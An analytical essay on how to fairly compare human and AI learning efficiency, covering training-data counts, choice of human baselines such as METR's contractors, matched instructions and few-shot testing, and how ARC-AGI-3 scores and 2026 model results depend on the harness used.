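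Genes could still contain a very good starting point, just as a short program can draw an intricate picture. Sutskever suggested that evolution gave people a small amount of the most useful information possible. Patel thinks this information mostly concerns how to learn, such as the settings that control learning and the errors the brain tries to reduce. On that view, evolution is more like the engineers' work of designing the training method than like pretraining. Dupoux and colleagues agree that in current AI, scientists and engineers fill evolution's role as the outer loop. A judge who counts evolution as part of the human's experience should therefore count decades of AI research as part of the model's.

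Childhood and schooling are a closer match for pretraining, since they also give the learner broad knowledge before specialised work, but there are still big differences. Dupoux and colleagues emphasise that children choose what to attend to and switch between watching, trying and asking, whereas engineers choose a model's data and the order of its training. Sutskever said that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply and wouldn't make the same mistakes.

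Childhood is the better choice for counting experience, even if the resemblance is loose, because a judge can estimate how many words, hours and exercises it involved. Evolution can't be measured in those units, and all human test-takers share it anyway.

#### Whether larger models would close the gap

The brain's size suggests another defence. Patel puts the largest models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, well below 100 trillion synapses, and larger models learn more from each token. He tests this with a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to their training runs when they developed Chinchilla:

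error = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. If developers divide a fixed computing budget optimally between size and data, the size term is 0.28 / 0.34, or 82%, of the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could grow by 82% before the total error got any worse. D could therefore fall by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10.

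A saving of that size closes little of a gap of 25,000 or more. The formula describes one family of training methods and may not hold for enormous models, but it makes scale alone an unlikely explanation. Patel concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether".

### Sutskever's argument from mathematics

Evolution might explain why people learn to walk or catch a ball so quickly, because their ancestors needed such skills for millions of years. Sutskever argues that mathematics and programming are far too recent for people to have evolved a special gift for them. If people also learn these reliably and from little data, he reasons, they probably "just have better machine learning, period".

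The argument is partly right, since no one is born knowing the rules of Python. But new skills can draw on old ones, and Chollet's list of innate knowledge includes small numbers and basic geometry. People also designed mathematics and programming languages for other people to learn. Notation that nobody could follow died out, so the subjects that survive suit human minds unusually well. Even so, people don't learn these subjects especially fast, as the thousand or so exercises for primary-school fractions in Koedinger's data show.

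If Sutskever is right that people have a better learning method, they would still have inherited it through evolution. But Chollet's test wouldn't correct for an inherited learning strategy, so people would deserve full credit for learning mathematics efficiently.

Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming, one with 10,000 hours of practice and the other with 100, which raises the question of where to start counting. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever answered that the student had "it", and that he had known someone like this as an undergraduate. That answer doesn't explain much. The second student may have spent years on school mathematics or puzzles, in which case the first had less than 100 times as much relevant experience. Patel suggested that pretraining could similarly give a model its 10,000 hours, because so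 much of the relevant practice is already in the text. To support Sutskever's reading, someone would have to match the students on what they knew at the start and then compare their progress, including on problems unlike the ones they had practised.

### What the senses add

Word counts leave out most of what a child takes in, and how much they omit depends heavily on the unit of measurement. Patel estimates that all sensory experience up to adulthood amounts to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would still be far less than the models get.

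The answer changes if we count raw bytes. If each of the million or so nerve fibres from an eye carries one byte a second, a child's two eyes will have delivered about 115 trillion bytes by about the age of four, after 16,000 waking hours. Ten trillion tokens of text, at roughly four bytes each, come to 40 trillion bytes, so by this count the child has received more data than the model. Most of the child's data is repetition, because a wall looks much the same from one second to the next. The true value of the data must lie somewhere between these extremes.

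Patel objects that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so all this sensory data can't be what makes people smart. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. His examples show that people can do without any one source of this data, but not that they could do without all of it, because a blind child still hears, touches and moves around, and a deaf child sees.

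Experiments with machines haven't settled the matter. Wai Keen Vong of New York University and colleagues trained a model on recordings from one child's head camera, and it learned to connect some words with what they refer to, Scientific American reported. A two-year-old knows far more than how to recognise a ball. In a newer test called EgoBabyVLM, leading models did poorly when they had to work from about 1,000 hours of footage from cameras on babies and toddlers, according to DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*.

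BabyLM's attempts to add pictures have also disappointed. Charpentier and colleagues report that no entry beat the organisers' own image-and-text models in 2024, and the only image-and-text entry in 2025 also scored below the organisers' models. But captioned pictures leave out much of what a child experiences. A baby can drop a spoon to see what happens, and Frank lists this kind of active, social experience among the possible reasons why children need so few words.

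### Training done by other people

People learn much of what they know from others who have already worked it out. A student can learn from a textbook in an afternoon what took mathematicians centuries to discover. Dupoux and colleagues note that many animals learn by watching one another, but that only people pass on knowledge through abstract symbols such as language. Human learning would look far less efficient if we counted all the effort behind the textbook as part of the student's experience.

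But a model trains on the same textbooks. If the judge counts inherited culture as part of a person's experience, it should count as part of the model's too, so it largely cancels out. The model also gets help that no student gets. Patel describes companies that hire at least hundreds of experts for each skill to write sample answers and marking guides, even for jobs as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files. During reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

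Patel's best argument works whichever way the judge treats pretraining. Suppose that pretraining on trillions of tokens only brings a model level with an educated adult. The two should then need similar amounts of teaching for each new skill. An educated programmer doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, but Patel says a pretrained model does.

Patel is right about learning that changes the weights. In-context learning is different, since a model can read the manual for an unfamiliar language and start using it straight away. A judge can measure how well the model uses the language and how far the language can differ from those it already knows. Even costly training can make economic sense, as Patel acknowledges, because a company trains a model once and can then use what it learned in billions of sessions, while every new surgeon has to go through medical school.

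### How the verdict changes with the count

| What the judge counts | Person | Machine | Who comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All language received | Up to 400 million words by age 20 | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens | Person, by 25,000 times or more |
| Raw bytes, including sight | About 115 trillion by age four | About 40 trillion for 10 trillion tokens of text | Roughly even |
| Play time per Atari game, 2015 | About 2 hours | About 38 days | Person, by about 450 times |
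| Play time per Atari game, 2021 | About 2 hours | About 2 hours | Roughly even |
| The same, plus earlier experience of the world | 2 hours and a lifetime | 2 hours, plus its designers' years of work on Atari | Machine, unless the designers' work counts |
| Driving lessons only | 10 to 20 hours | Vastly more | Person |
| Driving lessons and 16 years of life | About 93,000 hours | 1,000 to 10,000 times more, by Patel's estimate | Person, if he is right |
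| A new skill, learned through further training | A course and some exercises | Hundreds of experts and a great many attempts | Person |
| A new skill, learned from a manual or examples | Minutes to months | Seconds to hours | Depends on the skill |
| Calendar time from newborn or untrained | About 20 years | Months | Machine |

The relevant row depends on the claim. If a company says its system learns as efficiently as a human, all prior experience counts, from birth for the human and from untrained weights for the system. Nobody has yet shown a model that acquires a teenager's range of abilities from only as many words as a teenager has encountered. BabyLM's entrants are small academic teams, so a large company might do better, but it would have to demonstrate this.

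To test a claim that the system can learn a new job, the judge should start counting experience later. An employer hires an educated adult and would likewise deploy a pretrained model, so the judge can leave out the general education of both and count only the practice and instruction they need after it. The company still describes the model's pretraining, but doesn't have to match it to a person's schooling. Practice on the job being tested counts whenever it took place. If experts wrote 10,000 sample answers for that job before the model's release, the model has already been trained for the job, and its performance on the first day doesn't show how fast it learns.

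## Choose the people and match the instruction both sides receive

An employer who compares an AI system with an educated adult has to decide which adult to use. A recent school leaver, an accountant from another firm and the accountant who has kept this firm's books for ten years would set very different standards on the same bookkeeping task. The employer also has to check what instruction each side received before the test. If only the people got a lesson, the comparison partly measures the effect of that lesson.

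### Which people to compare with

Almost any adult is a suitable comparison for a task that nobody has practised, such as one of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. For professional work, the comparison should be with people who do that work. A system that reads medical scans should be compared with practising radiologists, because most adults can't read scans at all and outperforming them shows little. The Competent level of Morris and colleagues applies this kind of standard in most fields at once, so it compares the system with a composite of skilled people rather than any one person. The best performers alive are a sensible standard only for a claim of superhuman skill.

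Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, compares AI systems with educated adults. It divides the mind into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The framework lists six kinds of learning, including forming concepts, picking up a skill by watching someone and improving through practice. It also names learning as one of the areas where existing benchmarks have large gaps.

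Under this plan, testers give a system many tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, and an outside party audits the results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. The sample should represent the adult population, except that everyone in it has finished upper secondary school. The result is a profile showing what percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty.

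DeepMind's researchers say they require schooling because real-world situations call for knowledge that people usually develop through formal education. That is reasonable if the claim concerns office work, but it would exclude the Kpelle farmers who didn't re-sort cards, and they are as much an example of human general intelligence as anyone else. A judge who uses this sample should state that the machine is being compared with schooled people.

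The way the framework interprets a profile is harder to defend. If a system scores below the human median in even one faculty, DeepMind's researchers say it has significant cognitive weaknesses. By that rule, most people have them too. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. The g factor makes the real share higher, but even if every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, it would be only about 1 in 11. An adult who is at least average at everything is therefore another composite, though a much less extreme one than a radiologist who is also a tax lawyer.

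Testers could use the same data to make a fairer comparison by finding each person's weakest faculty and counting how many are at least as strong as the system's weakest. They should also distinguish a low score from a missing ability. A system at the 40th percentile for memory remembers as well as many people do, but one near zero lacks an ability that nearly everyone has.

Giving a system internet search can also turn a test of what it remembers about history into a test of how well it searches. DeepMind's researchers would still test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They accept the awkward result that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, the software that controls what it sees and can do. At a minimum, they would require that people taking the test get the same tools.

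### How much longer newcomers take than regulars

Two skilled professionals can take very different amounts of time over the same job, so choosing professionals isn't enough. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) showed this with real problems from a software project at METR, a research group that tests AI systems. The project's regular maintainers fixed the problems as part of their work and recorded how long each took. METR then gave some of the same problems to outside contractors. Its contractors are skilled professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, and most attended leading universities.

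On the four problems with times for both groups, the maintainers took 5 to 20 minutes and the contractors took 69 to 113, which is 5 to 18 times as long. The contractors' work was also sometimes worse. Two of their fixes earned full marks, one needed small corrections, and one scored 0.25 out of 1. All four problems come from one project, and the contractor received a slightly different version of one of them, so they can't give a reliable ratio for software work in general. But a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

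Contractors often didn't know the tools the project used, or had to remind themselves how a statistical method worked. The models that METR tried on the same problems, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, had knowledge of the tools but handled the larger context of the project poorly. A maintainer added simple comments to ten files in less than five minutes, while the models failed at the same job in all of about 30 attempts. Those models are long out of date, but the gap between contractors and maintainers doesn't depend on them.

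The gap matters because METR reports a model's ability in units of human time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. The formula is

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where p is the model's chance of success, h is its time horizon, t is the time people need for the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to 0.5. The o1 model had a horizon of about 39 minutes. If we set β to 1 for illustration, the formula gives it an 89% chance on a five-minute task and a 32% chance on an 81-minute one. Yet one of METR's problems took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, so the same job fits both descriptions.

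Across all the problems, the models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. A model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a working day.

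Suppose a new system fixes the 81-minute problem in half an hour. The company could truthfully say that the system works more than twice as fast as a human professional, even though it takes six times as long as the maintainer, who is also a professional. The two people differ largely in what the maintainer has learned about this project, so a claim of human-level work has to state how long the human had been in the job. If a business relies on long-serving staff, the maintainer is the right comparison, and the system should get a fair chance to read the project's files and history first. The judge can then record how much preparation the system needed to catch up.

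### People who fail, quit or never take the test

People in a human baseline also fail, and the way testers treat those failures changes the standard. METR's contractors made 558 attempts at its longer tasks, and 286 succeeded. METR uses only the successful attempts to calculate how long a task takes people. Kwa and colleagues also calculated the contractors' time horizon the way they would a model's, and got about an hour and a half, although METR was paying the contractors for up to eight hours per task.

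They consider that figure artificially low. Some contractors lacked the expertise for a task, and others seem to have been bored or interrupted. The payment scheme also encouraged them to give up early on a task if they expected to earn more on another. These are good reasons not to conclude that a model with a two-hour horizon has surpassed humans. But leaving out every failure biases the estimate too. If only the quickest people finish a hard task, it appears shorter than it is, and a model that completes it gets too little credit. The contractors' unfamiliarity with the work has the opposite effect, making the task appear longer. Nobody knows how far the two effects cancel out.

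In a January note on the limits of these measurements, METR (2026) adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its contractors. It estimates that different reasonable conventions for human times could change a model's horizon by more than a factor of 1.25.

METR estimates that 31 tasks in its enlarged set take people eight hours or more, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that only five of them have measured human times. METR also warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Measured human times therefore become scarce at about the length of a working day, while people take weeks or months to learn a job.

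### The model that had no practice

Even with the right people, a comparison can go wrong if only one side learns what the test requires. In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2024), Lampinen examined such a case in detail, involving sentences like "The actors that the boy behind the daughters interrupts are famous." The verb "interrupts" must be singular because its subject is "boy", but the plural nouns "actors" and "daughters" make it easy to choose "interrupt" by mistake.

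Yair Lakretz and colleagues had tested people on sentences of this kind in 2021 and language models in 2022. The people were in a laboratory, knew they were in an experiment, began each session with 40 training trials and learned after every trial whether they had answered correctly. The models got only the beginning of a sentence, which AI researchers call zero-shot testing. Each field was following its normal practice. On the hardest sentences the models did worse than chance, and this type of model seemed unable to handle such grammar the way people do.

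Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, repeated the test with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and put correct sentences before each question. One version had two sentences, including "The computer that the children build is fancy," and another had eight. Supplying examples is called few-shot testing. Any improvement comes from in-context learning or from understanding the task better.

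The table gives the percentage of errors for each noun pattern. Each pattern lists the nouns in order, with S for singular and P for plural, so the sentence about the actors is PSP. The last column shows how people did the first time they met an agreement error in each pattern after training.

| Pattern | Chinchilla, no examples | Two examples | Eight examples | People, first time after training |
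|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSS | 25% | 4% | 4% | 15% |
| SSP | 72% | 8% | 8% | 33% |
| SPS | 15% | 12% | 4% | 27% |
| SPP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| PSS | 41% | 6% | 6% | 62% |
| PSP | 92% | 19% | 16% | 54% |
| PPS | 9% | 0% | 1% | 20% |
| PPP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |

Without examples, Chinchilla got the PSP sentences wrong 92% of the time. Two examples cut that to 19%, although both had a simpler structure than the test sentences. That error rate was lower than people's average over the whole experiment. A model a tenth of the size, with 7 billion parameters, was wrong 25% of the time with two examples and 22% with eight. When Lampinen nested the sentences one level deeper, Chinchilla's error rate on the hardest pattern rose to 39%, which was still below the human rate on the easier PSP sentences.

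The last column comes from Lampinen's reanalysis of the human data, which Lakretz had shared. The first time they met a PSP error after training, people were wrong 54% of the time, about the same as if they had guessed. They may have improved with further practice, but each person met this kind of error only five times, and the trend narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. With 55 people, the 54% figure has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. The result casts doubt on the assumption that people could do these sentences easily from the start, though it doesn't prove that they start out guessing.

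The two tests still differed substantially. The people read Italian and the model read English, which marks verbs differently. People had to notice a mistake and could respond at any point up to the end of the sentence, while Lampinen checked which form of the verb the model thought more probable at the point where the verb was due. Chinchilla had also trained on far more language than anyone hears or reads, so the result doesn't show whether it learned grammar efficiently. It hadn't memorised the answers, because a search of its main source of web text found none of the test sentences. Chinchilla dates from 2022, so these numbers aren't evidence about current models. They do show that a few lines of text before a question can take a model from apparently lacking an ability to scoring better than people.

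### Performance and competence

Psychologists commonly distinguish between competence, which is what someone knows or could do, and performance, which is what they do on a given occasion. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), argues that researchers who compare people with machines neglect this distinction, though specialists in infants and animals rely on it.

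Babies may drop toys because they have poor control of their hands, so dropping a toy reveals little about whether a baby knows that things fall. Psychologists therefore used a test that didn't depend on hand control. They showed babies objects that rested on a surface and objects that seemed to float. The babies looked longer at the floating ones, as if surprised, which revealed knowledge that their everyday behaviour had hidden.

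Making a test fairer can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps only because their vocal tract is unsuited to speech. To remove that obstacle, researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, so a difference remained even when he didn't have to speak.

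Firestone suggests making comparisons between people and machines fair by giving the machine human limits, such as passing pictures through a simulated retina, or by giving people the machine's limits. For example, some image-recognition programs confidently labelled patterns of visual noise as objects such as a crossword puzzle. This seemed bizarre until researchers asked people to pick from the same restricted list of labels and found that they agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.

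The third way is to give each side its own version of the task. Psychologists who study how rewards affect learning use water for rats, stickers for children and money for adults. Animals can't understand instructions, so comparative psychologists, who study different species, often convey a task by training the animal on many examples. On this view, example sentences explain the test to a language model, and are as necessary as telling a human volunteer which button to press.

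In a recent parallel to Nim's case, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, gave people and models matching instructions for a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others show red half the time. The player gets 2 to 15 presses, with some buttons unavailable on each press, and then has to name the 90% button. A perfect player would be right in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who finished all their games averaged about 61%, as did the best model.

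Guiomar and colleagues found a difference behind that tie by separating losses caused by pressing unhelpful buttons from losses caused by drawing the wrong conclusion from the results. Several models that reasoned at length matched or beat people at drawing conclusions. But every model lost more than people did by pressing unhelpful buttons, and the gap was statistically significant for all but one. The test conditions still differed somewhat, since people clicked on a screen that blocked invalid choices and models replied in text. But differences in instructions no longer explain the gap, which is directly relevant to learning because a new employee has to work out what to find out as well as what to conclude.

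The idea of competence is easy to abuse. Lampinen notes that critics complain that claims about it can hardly be proved wrong. A company whose system fails a test can always say that the system has the ability and the test didn't bring it out. The judge can prevent this by agreeing with the company beforehand on the instructions, examples and tools, and then accepting the result. For a claim about paid work, performance is also what matters. A surgeon who knows what to do but can't do it in an operating theatre isn't competent in the sense patients care about.

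People's competence can be exaggerated too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring animals or machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do. People made more errors on easier sentences than Chinchilla did on the deepest ones, where its error rate was 39%. Without that comparison, someone might have concluded from Chinchilla's errors that it didn't really understand grammar.

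The remedy is to test people rather than guess how they would respond. Earlier researchers had found that models could judge whether one sentence follows from another even when the accompanying instruction was irrelevant. They took this as a sign that models don't use instructions as people do, because they assumed that irrelevant instructions would confuse people. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* They collected nearly 600 responses from people online and found that people coped with irrelevant instructions about as well as the models did. When the instructions were misleading, people followed them, as the earlier researchers had assumed, while most of the models tended to carry on with the original task.

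### Whether the examples do the model's work

An obvious objection to few-shot testing is that somebody has to choose the examples. Choosing cases that show what matters may be the hardest part of a problem, and if a researcher does it for the model, the score partly reflects the researcher's intelligence.

Lampinen's experiment gives good evidence against this for the nested sentences. None of the examples came from the hardest pattern, and they shared no nouns, verbs or prepositions with the test. In one variation, all eight examples were ordinary sentences without nesting, and the model still did much better than people on the hardest pattern. Stronger evidence comes from a version without examples, which introduced the test sentence as the work of the linguist Noam Chomsky. Although an introduction like that can't teach grammar, it reduced errors for every pattern. Performance on the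 hardest one was still worse than chance.

A more likely explanation is that the model's training text includes careless forum posts, jokes and bad translations as well as careful prose. A sentence given without context does little to indicate that the continuation should be grammatical. Lampinen compares zero-shot testing to shouting a question at a stranger in the street. Developers now train most models to follow instructions, so this particular problem should be rarer. A model can still respond to a different task from the one the tester intended, as a person can.

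The objection is much stronger when testers tune the examples. An engineer who tries 50 sets of examples on the test itself and reports the best has used the answers to train the system by hand. Unbalanced examples can also affect results. When Lampinen shuffled sentences from different prompts, one mixture contained too many examples of a single pattern, which noticeably increased errors on some others. So testers should report results from several sets of examples, including those that worked badly.

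Banning preparation altogether would be unfair to the model. Psychologists often refine the instructions for human volunteers through pilot studies, and Lampinen argues that similar work on a model's prompt may be necessary for a fair test. METR adjusts its software on a small set of practice tasks and then runs the model on separate ones. For its 2025 paper, this adjustment took two to three weeks of an engineer's time for each of two models and very little for the rest.

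If an engineer spends three weeks preparing a system for each new job, anyone judging the claim that it can learn new jobs should count those weeks as instruction, just as an employer would count a trainer's time. The company can't leave them out when it says the system learns quickly. If the engineer spends three weeks preparing the system once, for all future jobs, that work is part of building the product.

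Nobody has tested people on the nested sentences after showing them only the two example sentences, or given the model 40 trials with feedback. With both results, a judge could see how much each side gains from the same instruction, which is closer to a measure of learning than any single score.

### Conditions to match and report

Readers can check these details only if the testers publish them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what models know about chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the testers recruited them. It also asks what resources people could use and how their test differed from the model's. Developers who ran no human test should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with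 this standard. All three developers included some of the recommended details, but coverage was inconsistent, and a few details appeared in none of the reports.

Those reports dealt with dangerous knowledge, where developers have a strong reason to be careful, so a judge shouldn't expect an AGI announcement to include everything below, but it's worth asking for whatever is missing. Some conditions can't be identical for both sides. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes, for instance, that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without getting tired. When conditions differ, the tester should describe the difference and say which side it probably helps.

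| Condition | What to match | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| People | A group that fits the claim: any adults for unfamiliar puzzles, experienced staff for a claim about replacing them | Number, qualifications, recruitment, and time spent in this job or on this project |
| Instructions | The same information about the goal and the scoring | The full wording for both sides |
| Examples and practice | The same number, with or without feedback on both sides | Who chose the examples, how many versions they tried and the results of each |
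| Preparation by engineers or trainers | Similar effort for each side | Hours spent, and whether each new task needs them again |
| Tools | The same access to search, notes, calculators and AI assistance | Anything that one side had and the other lacked |
| Time and attempts | The same number of tries, and enough time for each side | Time taken, cost, and whether the score is an average or the best try |
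| Input and answers | Formats that each side can handle, with the same choice of answers | Differences in language, display or response |
| Motivation | A reason for people to keep trying | Pay, bonuses, and how many people gave up |
| Failures | The same rule for excluding failed attempts | Every attempt, including those the testers left out |
| Scores | The same grading for both | The spread among people, the margin of error, and which human times are only estimates |

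## Use tasks that are new to both sides

A test that gives people and machines the same instructions is still unfair if only one side has practised the task. Chollet tried to prevent this in 2019 with ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. ARC-AGI-3, released a year later, uses small video games instead. It is probably the best-documented comparison of how people and machines learn something unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs all three tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

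### How a game works

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The actions vary from game to game but include at most five keys, an undo key and a click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. Players know which actions they have, but nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. The prompt for models, which *ARC-AGI-3* prints in full, explains only how to submit a move and that the goal is to win the game.

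Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial, easy enough that someone pressing keys at random might pass it. Later levels add new mechanics and combine them with earlier ones. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which black pieces move together with their mirror images, and the player wins by covering every yellow target. Players have to discover both facts for themselves. The third level adds a horizontal mirror line that they can move.

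The designers wanted the games to depend only on the innate knowledge on Chollet's list, so they used no letters, numbers, pictures of real things or conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed from one another. For example, if separate programs for two games came to 2,000 lines together, the designers considered the games too similar if a single program of 1,000 lines or fewer could solve both. This check didn't cover resemblance to commercial video games, which the designers apparently used their own judgement to avoid.

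The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private. It uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models, which creates a small risk of leaks because the games pass through the companies' servers. The other 55 are for a prize competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics.

### How the score works

For each level that a machine completes, the score is

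level score = (human moves / machine's moves)², up to a maximum of 115%

The human figure is the median number of moves among people who completed the level. If that figure is 10, a machine that needs 20 moves scores 25%, and one that needs 100 would score 1%. Testers stop the machine once it has used five times the human figure, at which point it could score only 4% on the level.

Later levels count for more, with a weight of 1 for the first level, 2 for the second and so on. Here is an invented game, shortened to five levels:

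| Level and weight | Human moves | Machine's moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 115% | 3.45 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 4.00 |
| 5 | 10 | Not finished | 0% | 0 |

The points add up to 8.95 out of 15, or about 60%. Each game's score is also capped at the weighted share of levels completed, here 10 out of 15, so extra efficiency on easy levels can't make up for a level the machine never finished. The overall result is the average across all games. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the 1.15 as well, which would allow 132% on a level, but the paper's text and Han and colleagues both give 115%.

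The result also depends on how many moves a machine uses, so it isn't simply the share of games solved. A machine that finished every level of every game but used 41% more moves than the human figure would score about 50%.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

The foundation tested members of the public in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, while *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 people, who tried 414 candidate games. Each person attended a 90-minute session and had one attempt at each game. They received at least $115 for the session and $5 more for each game they solved.

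A game stayed in the test only if at least two people, usually out of about ten, completed all its levels. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, and it doesn't mean that a typical person can. On the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried the game r11l solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35. ARC-AGI-2 used a similar rule. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two to ten people tried each of its tasks, and at least two solved it.

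This selection favours people. The designers revised or dropped games that nearly everyone failed, so the test can't include anything a machine could learn but people couldn't. But the 42% may understate what people can do. Half of the failed attempts ended within six minutes, although players had 20 minutes before anyone asked them to stop. Like METR's contractors, some players probably gave up on a hard task because they expected to earn more on the next one.

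The human figure in the formula also changed, having first come from the second-best player on each level. In April 2026 the foundation switched to the median player and raised the maximum for a level from 100% to 115%. One reason was luck, because on at least one level an early choice that players couldn't judge might put the lowest possible number of moves out of reach. The old maximum also meant that someone who fell short of the human figure on one level scored below 100% overall, even if they were far better than it on every other level. ARC Prize put the overall effect on scores at half a percentage point, but the effect can be much larger for a player who finishes every level. If the second-best player needed 10 moves and the median player 15, someone who also took 15 would have scored 44% on that level under the old rule and 100% under the new one.

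Even the new standard is well above the average participant's performance, because the median leaves out everyone who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the public gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI doesn't show the calculation, and a low human score makes its models look better. But the estimate is plausible given the 42% success rate, since people also earn points for levels they complete in games they don't finish. A judge should therefore ask whether "human level" means about 48%, the average tester's estimated score, or 100%, which requires matching the median finisher's efficiency on every level.

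### From under 1% to a full score

In March 2026, the best of the four leading models the foundation tested scored 0.5%. By November, a model had a perfect score. In the table, the standard harness is the foundation's own software, which works the same way for every company's model. The provider's harness uses the features each company built to manage its model's memory.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
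|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard scores for October and November come from Faisal's (2026) news report in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one score per model without naming the harness, so Fable's 97.7% is in the last column only because it is far above the model's standard score.

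People who quote these scores often mix the two columns. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score and a very large improvement in two months.

### What the harness changes

OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly on the standard harness. After each move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again from those. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public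 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

Astra's score of 99.9% depends on the same two features. Keeping private reasoning may matter less. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra should have had little private reasoning to keep, yet it scored 96.7% on the provider's harness and 35.2% on the standard one. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from remembering what happened in the game.

The provider's harness is fairer for comparing a model with people because it lets the model keep its thoughts between key presses, as the people tested in San Francisco could. It also resembles what customers use, so it suits a claim about a product. The standard harness is useful for comparing companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

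A test can allow memory features and still restrict other kinds of help. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet's rule allows general settings that are open to all customers and not designed for this test. It excludes software built to solve the test or containing knowledge of its format.

Models can score much higher with such help. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had the model write its theory of each game as a computer program. The harness checks the program against every move so far, uses it to search for a plan, and stops as soon as the game does something the program didn't predict. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public games with this harness, compared with 58.7% in Anthropic's ordinary coding software. Claude Opus 4.8's score on the ten hardest games fell from 72.9% to 58.8% when written notes replaced the program.

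In these results, the model supplies the theories about each game, but the engineers supply part of the method for testing them. People in the study had to find their own method, so a judge should count Schema as instruction unless the company sells it as part of the product. It is unclear how widely such help carries over to new games. For *ARC-AGI-3*, researchers built harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. On games outside those three, one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35.

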